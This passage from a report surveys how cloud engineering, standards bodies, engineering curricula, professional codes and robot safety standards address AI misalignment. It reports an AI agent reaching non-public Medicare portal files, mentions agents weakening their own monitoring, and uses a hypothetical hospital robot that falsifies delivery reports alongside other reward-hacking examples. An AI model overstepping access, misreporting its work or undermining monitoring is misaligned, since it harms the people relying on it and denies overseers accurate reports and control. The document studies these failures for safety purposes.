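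STRATUS avoids conflicts by letting only one agent make changes. Real clouds have many teams, and soon perhaps many agents, working at once. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same virtual machine. One has to delete it permanently, and the other has to delete and rebuild it. If the rebuilding agent deletes the machine first, the other agent's delete command fails, and that agent retries until it deletes the replacement. Both agents did what their users asked, but the user who wanted a rebuilt machine is left without one.

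Their system, CloudWeaver, keeps a shared record of resources and checks each command against it before the cloud provider carries it out. It delays or refuses conflicting commands and gives the agent the reason. CloudWeaver addresses conflicting instructions and out-of-date information, which are closer to the "structural risk" of Shah and colleagues than to misalignment. But the record also includes who changed each resource and for what purpose, which investigators would want to know if an agent's behaviour didn't match its stated purpose.

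*Beyond Task Completion* (2025), a framework for evaluating cloud agents, comes closest to the case of the hospital robot. It warns that agents may appear to perform well while violating policies or skipping checks, so it tests whether an agent consulted the rules and ran its diagnostics, as well as whether it finished the job. Such a test could expose the robot's false reports, but it would not by itself distinguish a robot that had learned to cut corners from one that had lost track of the rules. The framework treats both as failures of behaviour.

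*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, argues that quizzing a model about logs and configurations reveals little about whether it can avoid unsafe actions. A realistic test would give the agent incomplete evidence and limited permissions, and require it to follow policies and recover from its own mistakes. The survey cites early ITBench results in which agents completed only 13.8% of reliability tasks and 25.2% of security and compliance tasks, so it was natural to worry about incompetence first.

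Engineers who already run agents seem to have similar priorities. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 38% of the practitioners surveyed ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability and robustness, as their top priority. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%. Misalignment was not one of these options, so the survey can't show how many respondents had considered it. Many teams limited what their agents could do without permission, mainly to make them reliable, though the same limits would also restrict a misaligned agent.

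These papers are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. STRATUS is an example of systems researchers working on agent safety, but it appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, so it doesn't show that systems conferences have taken up the subject. Better evidence would come from the recent programmes of SIGCOMM and NSDI in networking, OSDI and SOSP in computer systems, and HotNets and HotOS, two workshops for early ideas. We have not checked those programmes for papers and sessions on AI safety, so we draw no conclusions from them about either field.

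### What an agent protocol leaves out

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let machines from different makers communicate. *Agentic AI communications*, an IETF blog post from January 2026, discussed which standards AI agents might need. A session in Shenzhen followed in March, and engineers met in Vienna in July to decide whether to form a working group.

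The proposed charter in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) is unusually explicit about misbehaving models. It excludes "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating, and standards for how agents behave, plan or make decisions. But limiting the damage a misbehaving model does is in scope. A protocol could, for instance, make an agent ask its user for confirmation before it acts.

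This is a reasonable division of labour for a body that standardises messages, because a protocol can specify what a payment request looks like but can't determine why an agent sent it. Much of what the charter includes would still be useful against a misaligned agent. Agents would have identities separate from their users', so an opercould revoke an agent's access without locking out the person. An agent could hold fewer permissions than its user, and records would distinguish what each did. Shah and colleagues want much the same controls for an AI system that its developers treat as an untrusted insider. But the charter's stated reasons are privacy, authorisation and accountability, and the only model failure it mentions is hallucination, which is an error rather than misalignment.

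The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record that participants favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 in a show of hands, but only 38 thought the initial scope was correct, while 124 did not. The recorded discussion suggests that leaving out agent behaviour was a minor part of this disagreement. Most critics wanted a narrower task, a clearer definition of "agent" or a different account of how agents should share context. Only one participant objected to excluding behavioural security altogether, and the examples given were fake calls and synthetic media, which are forms of misuse.

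Another participant made a point that bears more directly on misalignment, arguing that an audit record is of little use unless it also identifies someone who remains responsible for the agent after sessions end and credentials expire. The draft charter left identity to other IETF groups, and the participant asked whether any of them would cover lasting ownership. A co-chair compiled the minutes with an AI agent and marked the speakers' names as provisional, so the votes and general arguments are more reliable than the attributions. The group had no charter before the Vienna meeting, and its later status is unclear.

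### An agent in the Medicare portal

People who operate networked systems will have to deal with AI agents even if they never deploy one, as an incident in Australia shows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the government's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) described officials as furious about the delay.

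The breach was misalignment if the agent recognised that the files were off limits and bypassed the restriction because they would help with its research, but a mistake if it thought the files were public. The engineers who ran the portal could not tell which it was from their side of the connection. They had not trained the agent or chosen to use it, and they saw an intrusion much like one by a human attacker.

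Some of these researchers' usual defences work regardless of why a client misbehaves. Castro and Liskov relied on access control to limit the damage from faulty clients, because replicas can agree on a record even if a client has filled it with bad data. A portal that rejects every request without the right permission will also reject such requests from a misaligned agent, unless the agent finds a flaw in the permission check.

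Recovery is harder. STRATUS can undo a bad change to a cloud, but reading a file doesn't affect its severity score, and a rollback can't make an outsider forget the contents. Byzantine fault tolerance has the same gap, and Castro and Liskov say that their algorithm doesn't stop a faulty replica from leaking information. The identities that the IETF charter proposes might help an operator trace an agent to its owner if the agent presents its credentials. An agent that has found a way past the login may never present them, and an operator without good logs may then have to wait for the agent's developer to report the breach.

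## What do engineering degrees teach about AI safety?

Engineering students have to learn something about ethics and public safety, but the main US accreditation criteria for robotics, electrical and mechanical degrees don't mention AI. The criteria for computing degrees are beginning to include it, usually as "responsible AI", which may not cover misalignment. What students hear about misalignment therefore depends mostly on their teachers.

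### How a topic gets into a degree

An accreditor can require a topic, a model curriculum can recommend it, or a teacher can decide to include it. Accreditation has the most force because a university has to show that it meets every criterion, but the criteria are short. ABET, the main accreditor of engineering and computing degrees in the United States, names subject areas and lets the university decide which courses cover them. A model curriculum is far more detailed, but no university has to follow it. A teacher can add a lecture next term without asking an accreditor, but the lecture may disappear when that teacher leaves.

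A university can also meet a safety criterion without covering misalignment, for example with a final project on how hard a delivery robot would hit somebody in a corridor.

### Electrical, mechanical and robotics degrees

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–27, list seven abilities that every engineering graduate should have. Two of them concern harm. Graduates must be able to design things "with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare", and to recognise their ethical responsibilities and weigh the effects of their work on society. ABET's definition of engineering design also includes considering risks.

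Each discipline adds its own subjects. Robotics and mechatronics students must study mechanical systems, electronic circuits, control systems and computer science, and learn to design systems in which software controls machinery. Electrical engineering students need advanced mathematics and enough engineering to design complex devices and software. Telecommunications students also learn to design and run networks, and mechanical engineering students cover thermal and mechanical systems. None of these lists includes AI, ethics or safety, so ethics and safety are covered through the two general abilities, and each university decides whether to teach AI.

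ABET suggests risk analysis as a topic for systems engineering degrees, but it means risks to cost, schedule and performance. The systems engineering criteria don't cover degrees in "control systems", because ABET exempts titles in which another word modifies "systems".

The criteria for some other disciplines include specific safety or ethics requirements. Mining students must cover health and safety and mine ventilation. Civil engineering students must apply a code of ethics to ethical dilemmas. The chemical engineering criteria that ABET put out for comment in October 2025 include "the hazards associated with these processes". A robotics clause could be just as short and might refer to the hazards of learned behaviour. However, agreement on such a clause is probably easier to reach when the hazard has a long record of accidents, which misaligned robots don't have.

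ABET does not seem to be planning an AI safety requirement for engineering degrees. Its *Proposed Changes*, a list of revisions open for comment in 2026, includes new wording for chemical and environmental engineering and a change to how the general engineering curriculum counts mathematics and science that students took before entry. The list's only proposal on AI is for computing degrees.

### Computing degrees

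ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* require graduates to make judgements "based on legal and ethical principles". Every programme must cover security, privacy and the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. Computer science students need "substantial coverage" of algorithms, programming languages and software development, but only "exposure" to networking and to parallel and distributed computing. A future distributed-systems engineer could therefore meet these criteria with fairly little teaching in distributed systems, and even less in the safety of AI agents that run on them.

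AI isn't on the list of computer science topics either. CSAB, which leads work on most of ABET's computing criteria, says ABET released a proposal in October 2024 to require substantial coverage of AI. The criteria for 2026–27 don't include this requirement.

CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) includes proposed criteria that would require degrees in AI and machine learning to cover "secure, ethical, and responsible AI" as one of seven fundamental topics. ABET was due to vote on the criteria on 6 November 2026, and if approved they would take effect in autumn 2027. The version ABET released a year earlier used the wording "ethics and responsible AI", so the later draft added security but not alignment. A teacher could meet the requirement with lectures on reward hacking, or with lectures only on stolen data, biased hiring software and copyright.

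A separate proposal would require every computing degree to teach "the responsible use of artificial intelligence". CSAB (2026) expects a final decision in autumn 2027, after a year of comment. The phrase appears among the techniques, skills and tools of computing practice, which suggests it mainly concerns students' own use of AI, such as checking code written by a chatbot. Someone could do this carefully and still deploy a robot that maximizes its reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

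| Degree | What ABET requires on ethics and safety | AI in the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical, mechanical, robotics | Public safety in design; ethical responsibilities | None |
| Computer science | Legal and ethical judgement; security, privacy and social impact | None yet; "responsible use" proposed |
| AI and machine learning (new criteria) | As for computer science, plus secure, ethical and responsible AI | Throughout |

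If these changes pass, students who train models will get the most explicit teaching on responsible AI, with no new requirements for those who build a robot's body and controller. ABET's criteria are a better guide to American degrees than to foreign ones, because many countries have their own accreditors.

### The model curriculum for computer science

*Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023; Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a computer science degree should contain. The guidelines come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and, for the first time, AAAI. They divide the subject into 17 areas and separate the topics every graduate must know from those for students who go deeper. The task force kept the compulsory part small so that universities would have room to specialise.

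Ethics is one of the 17 areas in CS2023, and most of the others also include a unit on it. AI has one, called "Applications and Societal Impact", and so do robot platforms. The networking area and the parallel and distributed computing area have none. Students of those subjects should still cover the general material on ethics, including a professional code, but CS2023 has no separate list of the ethical problems that networks or distributed services raise.

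No unit title in CS2023 mentions alignment or AI safety, though a unit on the societal impact of AI could easily cover both. One learning outcome in the human-computer interaction area, to "critique the outcomes of a design given its intent", would suit the hospital robot very well. But this outcome is for students who study the area in depth, and the topics around it are mostly about how designs affect their users.

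CS2023 is also getting old. The task force finished it in January 2024, and Kumar and colleagues wrote that generative AI, then about a year old in its current form, was too new for anyone to predict its effects on computer science education. Not counting informal comments, the AI area received two outside reviews over two drafts, compared with eight for algorithms. The last three full versions of the guidelines date from 2001, 2013 and 2023, so the next may not appear until the 2030s.

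Recommendations don't always reach the classroom. Vekhter and Biswas (2023) recount in *Responsible Robotics* that a 1991 ACM report recommended about 11 hours of teaching on ethical and social issues in an undergraduate degree. Later that decade, a project with a panel of 25 experts raised the figure to between 50 and 60 hours. About 25 years later, Vekhter and Biswas found that computer science departments had not widely adopted ethics teaching, despite considerable effort. ACM's *Curricular Practices Introduction* (2024), published alongside CS2023, calls educators "remiss" if they leave out the principles of responsible computing.

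### What control teachers want to change

The control community published its own plans for teaching in March 2023, in *Control education for societal-scale challenges* (Rossiter, Cassandras and colleagues, 2023). The paper expands on the education findings of the IEEE Control Systems Society's road map. It also draws on an earlier survey about the ideal first course in control, which collected almost 500 answers from instructors in 47 countries. The instructors favoured fewer proofs and more time on why control matters.

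Rossiter and colleagues want teachers to begin with applications and computer tools and bring in the mathematics gradually. They think students should start learning control by their second year, and that short online modules should replace the 400-page textbook. They also advise departments to choose more attractive course titles, such as "Building autonomous systems" or "Introductory AI for engineering systems". In their list of possible modules, they give "simple AI techniques" as an example of motivational content.

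None of the seven recommendations in the paper's summary concerns ethics or AI safety. This is understandable, because the paper is largely about attracting students to the field, and it assumes a short course has about 20 lecture hours. A week on misaligned planners would take up a noticeable part of that. Still, a course advertised as covering "autonomous systems" seems a natural place to explain how such systems go wrong.

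One of the paper's case studies already includes most of what a lesson on misalignment would need. At the University of California, Berkeley, about 1,500 students a year take a two-semester sequence that begins in their first year and covers circuits, machine learning and control. They finish by building a small robot car controlled by spoken commands. A learned component identifies each command, and a feedback controller drives the car. Together they are a very simple version of the planner and controller in the hospital robot. Because the learned component only classifies sounds, it could misidentify a command but could hardly pursue a wrong goal. To show misalignment, a teacher would need another exercise, such as rewarding a simulated car for the distance it covers and letting students watch it drive in circles.

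Such an exercise might spread without an accreditor's help. Instructors at 70 universities have adopted a take-home temperature laboratory that costs about $40 and comes with two heaters, two sensors and 23 ready-made lessons. Students compare a physics-based model with real measurements and find that the two don't match. This prepares them very well for working with safety filters, though it teaches them about errors in their equations rather than about wrong goals.

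### A week at a robot start-up

At the University of Texas at Austin, Vekhter and Biswas designed and tested a module on the social and ethical side of robotics. They added it to two technical courses, one for graduate students and one for advanced undergraduates, where it took up one week and one of five assignments. The students had already programmed small autonomous cars to avoid obstacles and work out their own position.

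After some reading and a written assignment, the students spent three classes running MediBots, an imaginary company that delivers medicines to homes. Semi-autonomous vehicles carry the packages to a neighbourhood, and drones take them to the door. On the first day, the students split into managers, engineers, operations staff and users, and each group planned its part of the business.

On the second day, the engineers had to halve the price of the drones, and the operations staff had to handle twice as many manual interventions with no money to hire anyone. Management had quietly agreed to share users' data with advertisers. Packages were disappearing in some neighbourhoods, people were damaging the robots, and cyclists in Austin were furious about robots travelling in the bike lanes at five miles an hour. On the last day, the class discussed lost jobs, inequality, and how an employee can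 object to a company's questionable practices.

This imaginative way of teaching ties ethics to engineering choices. Vekhter and Biswas give the example of a particle filter, which a robot uses to track many guesses about its position at once. A robot with too few guesses needs less computing power, but it may confuse two driveways and leave somebody's medicine with a neighbour. A student who has programmed such a filter can see how saving money on a processor might expose a patient's illness.

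The wrong driveway is a case of poor performance, however, and most of the troubles at MediBots begin with people. Vekhter and Biswas deliberately focused on competing human interests instead of the contradictory constraints on an individual autonomous agent. Their review of earlier work mentions attempts to keep robots' behaviour "well aligned to the ethical principles" of society, so they knew about the idea of alignment. A small addition would bring it into the role play. The operations team has to increase the uptime of deliveries by 20% per worker, and the engineers could decide to train the planner to raise that number. The class would then have to work out how the robots might learn to raise it other than by delivering more medicine.

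### Opinions, knowledge and conduct

At the end of the module, 33 graduate students and 28 undergraduates answered an anonymous survey. Nearly all agreed that roboticists should consider the social effects of their work. They also reported a new appreciation of social and ethical factors and thought robotics courses should normally include such modules. One wrote that it was "pretty much the first time" a computer science class had focused on ethics.

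These answers show that the students liked the module and left with opinions its designers hoped for, but Vekhter and Biswas acknowledge that nobody surveyed the students beforehand, so we can't tell how much the module changed those opinions. For example, if 90% of the 61 respondents had already believed that roboticists should consider social effects, and 95% believed it afterwards, the module would have changed the minds of about three people.

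Knowledge and conduct are even further from what the survey measured. To test knowledge, researchers could give students the hospital robot's logs and ask what they would investigate. Unlike the Genoa study of doctoral students, the test should contain no hint that anything is wrong. To test conduct, researchers would have to follow students into a later project or job and see how often they raised concerns, preferably compared with classmates who had not taken the module.

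One week may also be too short to change what people do. Ferdman and Ratti (2024) argue in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* that ethics is like a skill, which students acquire through repeated practice. They defend embedded ethics, in which teachers put ethical problems into technical courses throughout a degree instead of leaving them to a separate class. A Harvard group that promotes this approach wants students to identify possible harms early in the design process, reduce them, and reason about conflicts between values.

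Ferdman and Ratti also criticise many existing programmes for vague goals, which often leave it unclear whether students should learn concepts, reflect on their duties or acquire a skill. They propose making ethical reasoning a habit. In their example, a computer scientist and a philosopher plan an ethics module for a course on robotics and autonomous control. The pair could show students that a self-driving car may be worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin, and make it the students' job to find and reduce such failures.

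Ferdman and Ratti's proposal is philosophical, and the paper doesn't test it on a class. They would judge a course by its planned activities, which are more informative than a list of topics. But a planned activity may not produce a habit, so someone would have to check the students later to find out whether it did.

A graduate who habitually looks for harm may still miss reward hacking if they have never heard of it. Teaching misalignment therefore requires some technical content as well as ethics, and a control or robotics lecturer may be better placed to teach that content than a visiting philosopher.

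Making the subject compulsory could also have a drawback. Some US research funders require the people they support to take ethics training, and Ferdman and Ratti worry that this can present ethics as just a requirement to meet. A new accreditation criterion on misalignment would reach many more students than a module in Austin, but some of them might learn only enough to pass.

### An AI safety textbook for engineers

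Engineering students who want to learn more can turn to books written for several disciplines. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks (2025) describes AI safety as a societal challenge that cuts across disciplines and explains it using safety engineering and economics. The 562-page textbook is for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates and covers malicious use, accidents, competition that erodes safety standards, and loss of control over autonomous systems, the risk closest to misalignment.

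Such a book can use safety engineering terms that many engineers already know. Its catalogue keywords include "tail events" and "black swans", which are rare events with very large consequences. Functional safety engineers also deal with rare events, and they can often use the record of similar parts to estimate how likely a motor or valve is to fail. No comparable record exists for how often a planner learns the wrong goal, so engineers can apply the familiar concepts to AI more easily than they can estimate the probability of failure.

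The book's library entry lists it under electrical engineering and automatic control engineering as well as AI. This makes it easier for control students to find, but it doesn't mean that control departments assign it. The number of control students who enrol on AI safety courses would be much better evidence of interest. The book is free to download, but an electrical engineering student would have to find time for it in a degree whose accreditation criteria don't mention AI.

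## What do professional codes and technical standards oblige engineers to do?

The main professional codes oblige engineers to protect the public, but none mentions misalignment. The ACM code comes closest, with a rule on machine learning and systems whose risks nobody can reliably predict. Professional societies seem to investigate few members for breaking such rules, and a 2018 experiment found no sign that the ACM code changes software developers' decisions. Technical standards have more force, because a customer, a certifier or a government can require them, but the best-known robot standards deal mainly with physical injury.

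### Four codes

IEEE, which has members in all four adjacent fields, requires them to put public safety first and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public". Its code mentions AI only once, in a promise to help society understand new technologies, "including intelligent systems", a phrase the board added unanimously in November 2017. A control engineer could keep that promise by giving a talk at a school. The duty to disclose dangers matters more for misalignment. An engineer who noticed that the hospital robots were inventing absent nurses would have to tell someone, but the code doesn't oblige anyone to look for such behaviour.

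IEEE (2023) also has separate principles for autonomous and intelligent systems. Creators of these systems must guard against "all potential misuses and risks", which would include misalignment, and the basis of a decision should "always be discoverable". These demands are too broad to act on easily, and nobody can yet fully meet the second for a planner built on a large neural network.

ACM (2018) is more specific, stating that its members should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine-learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". They should also analyse the "emergent properties" of systems and report any signs of risk, and they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.

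A planner that has learned to drop slow deliveries fits this description well. An engineer who took the rule seriously might check the fleet's records after a month to see whether the robots' behaviour had changed. But ACM doesn't define "extraordinary care" or set a schedule for reassessment, and it describes its code as a basis for decisions and "not an algorithm". An engineer who had never heard of reward hacking could reassess the robots every week and look only at collisions and battery life.

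A less prominent ACM rule concerns systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Where no suitable standards of care exist, computing professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed". This rule arguably applies to AI agents that run clouds and networks, but it sets no deadline and doesn't make anyone in particular responsible.

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, doesn't mention AI or autonomous systems. But if someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, the code requires the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. This rule would help a roboticist who wanted to stop a dangerous deployment only if they had recognised the danger.

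All three societies also expect engineers to stay within their competence, which could make them more or less attentive to misalignment. A control engineer might cite this rule to justify leaving the planner to the machine-learning team. Another might feel obliged to tell the hospital that nobody on the project can vouch for what the planner has learned, since ACM members must disclose a lack of necessary expertise. NSPE lets one engineer sign for a whole project only if each technical part is signed by the qualified engineers who prepared it, and it is unclear who would be qualified to sign for a learned planner.

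The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) adopted a code of conduct in 2018 that covers honesty, technical excellence, sustainability, diversity and obedience to the law (IFAC, 2019). The code addresses the ecological damage that technology can do, but not AI or the safety of the systems that control engineers build. It applies to committee members, officers, journal editors and event organisers, so it does not bind most control engineers.

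These codes are fairly old by the standards of AI. The latest change in the history published by NSPE (2026) dates from 2019 and concerns treating people with dignity. But the Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April 2026, and ICE (2026) gave the rise of AI as one of the reasons.

Roboticists also have a code of conduct for events, which covers how participants treat one another. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *RAS CARES* committee supports people who have experienced harassment, discrimination or bullying at the society's conferences and other activities. A researcher would break the code by bullying a student at a poster session but not by presenting a robot that deceives nurses, although that research might still raise questions under the IEEE code of ethics.

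### Who can complain, and about what?

Every IEEE member agrees to its code of ethics on joining, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society, but engineers who never join haven't agreed to it. State licensing boards in the United States adopt their own codes, which NSPE says overlap significantly with the NSPE code. A board can take away an engineer's licence, which is more serious than losing a membership, but many American engineers who design products inside a company don't need a licence.

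Under the version of its complaints procedure archived in August 2022, ACM normally expects a complaint within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of its ethics committee decides whether to pursue it, and an inquiry may follow. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and ACM can also bar people from its conferences or publications. Anyone it sanctions has 30 days to appeal to the ACM Appeals Committee.

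The time limit could be a problem when misalignment is discovered late. If a team carelessly deployed the hospital robots in January and a nurse discovered the false reports in December, a complaint about the deployment would be late, and the chair would have to decide whether to accept it. ACM may also decline a case if another organisation has a more substantial interest in it, and the hospital or the robot's maker would probably qualify.

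Complaints under the ACM code are rare. Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that the society had received five to ten a year since it updated the code in 2018. Two to five a year were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM received about 100 complaints a year about publications, such as alleged plagiarism, and 10 to 15 about harassment. Presumably fewer people were sanctioned under the code than were investigated. The figures don't show what the complaints were about, so none may have concerned product safety.

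IEEE is stricter about what complaints can cover. Its reporting line accepts only reports about IEEE's own business and activities, and explicitly excludes reports about members' employers. A member who believed that a robot company was hiding false delivery reports would have to raise it with the company or find a lawyer. IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) does allow complaints against any individual member, so in principle someone could report the engineer responsible, but it might be hard to separate that engineer's conduct from the employer's decisions.

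IEEE doesn't seem to publish yearly totals of sanctions, though it sometimes announces one. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) reported the five-year suspension of a senior member under a subsection that, by the code's numbering, covers harassment. Some members want IEEE to do more to help engineers before a case leads to sanctions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, a group of volunteers objected that IEEE had restricted its ethics committee, and asked it to restore ethics advice and support. An engineer with doubts about a planner would probably find advice more useful than a way to file a complaint.

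### Does reading a code change anyone's decisions?

A code that is rarely enforced may still influence people who want to behave well. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.

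Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on questions developers had posted online. Each dilemma offered two actions and an "unsure" option. In one, participants could take confidential data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. The groups showed no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. The result held when the team counted only students in the code group who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

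This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 25 percentage points in how many chose a given action. The comparison group had just read that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested whether a code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics, which is a harder test than comparing a code with nothing. The experiment also recorded only what participants said they would do.

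One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised official tests and made diesel cars pollute less during them. Judging by the response counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Among the students, 19 mentioned afterwards that they had recognised the scandal, and none of them would have written the software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were significantly more willing to write it.

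McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories may help developers see the consequences of their decisions. This is plausible, though the students who followed the news may already have been more cautious than their classmates. If the suggestion is right, engineers might learn more about misalignment from a real case, such as the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring, than from another clause in a code. The Volkswagen software did exactly what its designers wanted, so it was not itself misaligned.

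No one seems to have replicated the experiment. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) cites it alongside an older argument by Michael Davis that a code is central to advising engineers on how to conduct themselves. Research on codes in other professions is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), which reports a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites research showing that ethical frameworks often lack guidance that people can act on.

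A compulsory procedure may work better than a list of principles. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied projects in which developers had to use RESOLVEDD, a decision method from business ethics. Despite being required to use it, the developers still considered ethical questions and showed more responsibility. This gives some reason to look at technical standards, which often prescribe a procedure.

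### What the standards count as a hazard

A standard becomes binding when a hospital writes it into a contract, a certifier checks a product against it, or a law relies on it. Professional codes can add to its force, since NSPE members may approve only engineering documents that conform to applicable standards. These obligations vary widely in strength. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) compares the main instruments, including the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which is binding and mostly applies from 20 January 2027, and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, which is voluntary.

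Liu finds that robot-safety standards address physical hazards and how robots fit into larger systems. Liu's comparison does not list misalignment among the remaining gaps, but this reflects the paper's main focus, which is whether governments can see how robots are changing work and respond in time.

Four standards or families of standards are particularly relevant to autonomous machines. The last column of the table is inferred from what each one covers.

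| Standard | Hazard it addresses | Evidence it calls for | Would a competent system with the wrong goal count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Injury from a robot or the equipment around it | Risk assessment and tests of protective functions | Only if the goal led to dangerous movement |
| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | Unacceptable danger from a vehicle that drives itself | A safety case | Yes, if the goal made the driving dangerous |
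| IEEE 7000 series, ethics in system design | Conflict with the values of the people affected | Records that link those values to design requirements | Partly, since the records cover what designers asked for |
| BS 8611, ethical design of robots | Psychological, social and environmental harm | An ethical risk assessment | Yes, if the assessors thought of it |

ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the installation it works in. An engineer identifies how the machine could crush, trap or hit someone, then shows that guards, speed limits and emergency stops reduce the risk enough. Suppose a factory rewards a robot arm for the number of parts it packs, and the arm learns to hide broken parts at the bottom of the box. If it did this behind a fence, at a safe speed and with a working emergency stop, it could still meet the standard, even though customers would receive broken parts.

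UL 4600 is broader and requires a developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. The argument has to cover more than broken parts, because a vehicle can be dangerous even when all its parts work. If a robotaxi had learned to enter closed lanes to shorten its trips, the developer would have to address that. A robotaxi that learned to cancel on passengers in awkward places would be a nuisance, but the argument about road safety could still be sound.

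The IEEE 7000 series applies earlier, when a team is deciding what to build. IEEE 7000 describes a process in which developers find out what matters to the people a system affects and turn this into requirements. Nurses would presumably say they want the medicine to arrive. The team might then reward confirmed deliveries instead of closed jobs, which would remove the loophole that the hospital robot exploits. But even a model trained on a well-chosen reward can learn a different goal, so a complete set of records wouldn't show that the robot was aligned. IEEE 7001, on transparency, could make it easier for investigators to find out afterwards why a robot acted as it did.

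### An ethical risk assessment for the hospital robot

BS 8611 suits the hospital robot best because it can apply without a physical injury or a broken part. It is guidance, so designers must follow it only if a contract or regulator requires it. The British Standards Institution revised it in 2023. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, explain the 2016 edition, which lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, including deception, loss of trust, loss of privacy and loss of employment. It defines an ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and ...". An ethical risk assessment adds such harms to the physical ones that engineers already consider.

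Winfield and Winkle demonstrate the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear that tells stories and lets parents listen in remotely. They identify hazards, rate the risk of each as high, medium or low, and look for ways to reduce it. For example, a child might play with the bear obsessively, so they suggest that it should sometimes need to sleep. Parents might rely on it to mind the child, which Winfield and Winkle consider so risky that they would remove the function altogether. They also want the bear to keep a secure log, because otherwise nobody could investigate an accident.

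The same method could produce these entries for the hospital robot, with invented ratings:

| Hazard | Risk | Level | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | The robot closes a job without delivering, and a patient misses a dose | High | Only a nurse can close a delivery |
| Overtrust | Staff stop checking whether medicines have arrived | High | An alert goes to the ward when a job closes without a delivery |
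| Unequal service | Wards far from the lift wait longer | Medium | Managers compare deliveries by floor every week |
| Missing records | Nobody can reconstruct why a robot turned back | Medium | The robot stores its camera images and decisions for several days |

BS 8611 also advises designers on how to verify that a remedy works. Suppose the fleet handles 1,000 jobs a day and reports the recipient unavailable for 20 of them, and five of those reports are false. If staff phoned the wards about five of the 20 reports, chosen at random, they would catch at least one false report on about 81% of days. Ten calls would raise this to 98%. The check takes little time, and staff don't need to understand the planner to do it.

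Thinking of the first row is the difficult part. In the teddy bear example, "deception" means that a child comes to believe the bear has feelings for her. An assessor working through the list might decide that a box on wheels won't give anyone that impression and move on without considering false reports. Winfield and Winkle accept that the list is incomplete and the process subjective, and they found several hazards in their own example that the standard doesn't include. They advise design teams to involve the people who will use the robot and to repeat the assessment throughout its life. In the hospital, that would mean asking the nurses on the top floor, who know how slow the lift is.

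## What do conferences require authors to say about harm?

NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, require authors to consider how their research could harm society, but neither conference's rules mention misalignment by name. Some networking conferences also have ethics rules, which mainly protect people affected by a study while it is under way. Many authors answer general questions about harm briefly, and few seem to change their research in response to an ethics review.

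### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include an impact statement describing the research's possible effects on society, good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors of very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply to them. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and ethics advisers assessed the flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. According to Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, 13 papers reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets. The organisers considered the process a success, according to a statement of theirs quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021).

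Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, including 25% of theory papers and 2% of applications papers. Ashurst and colleagues also cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

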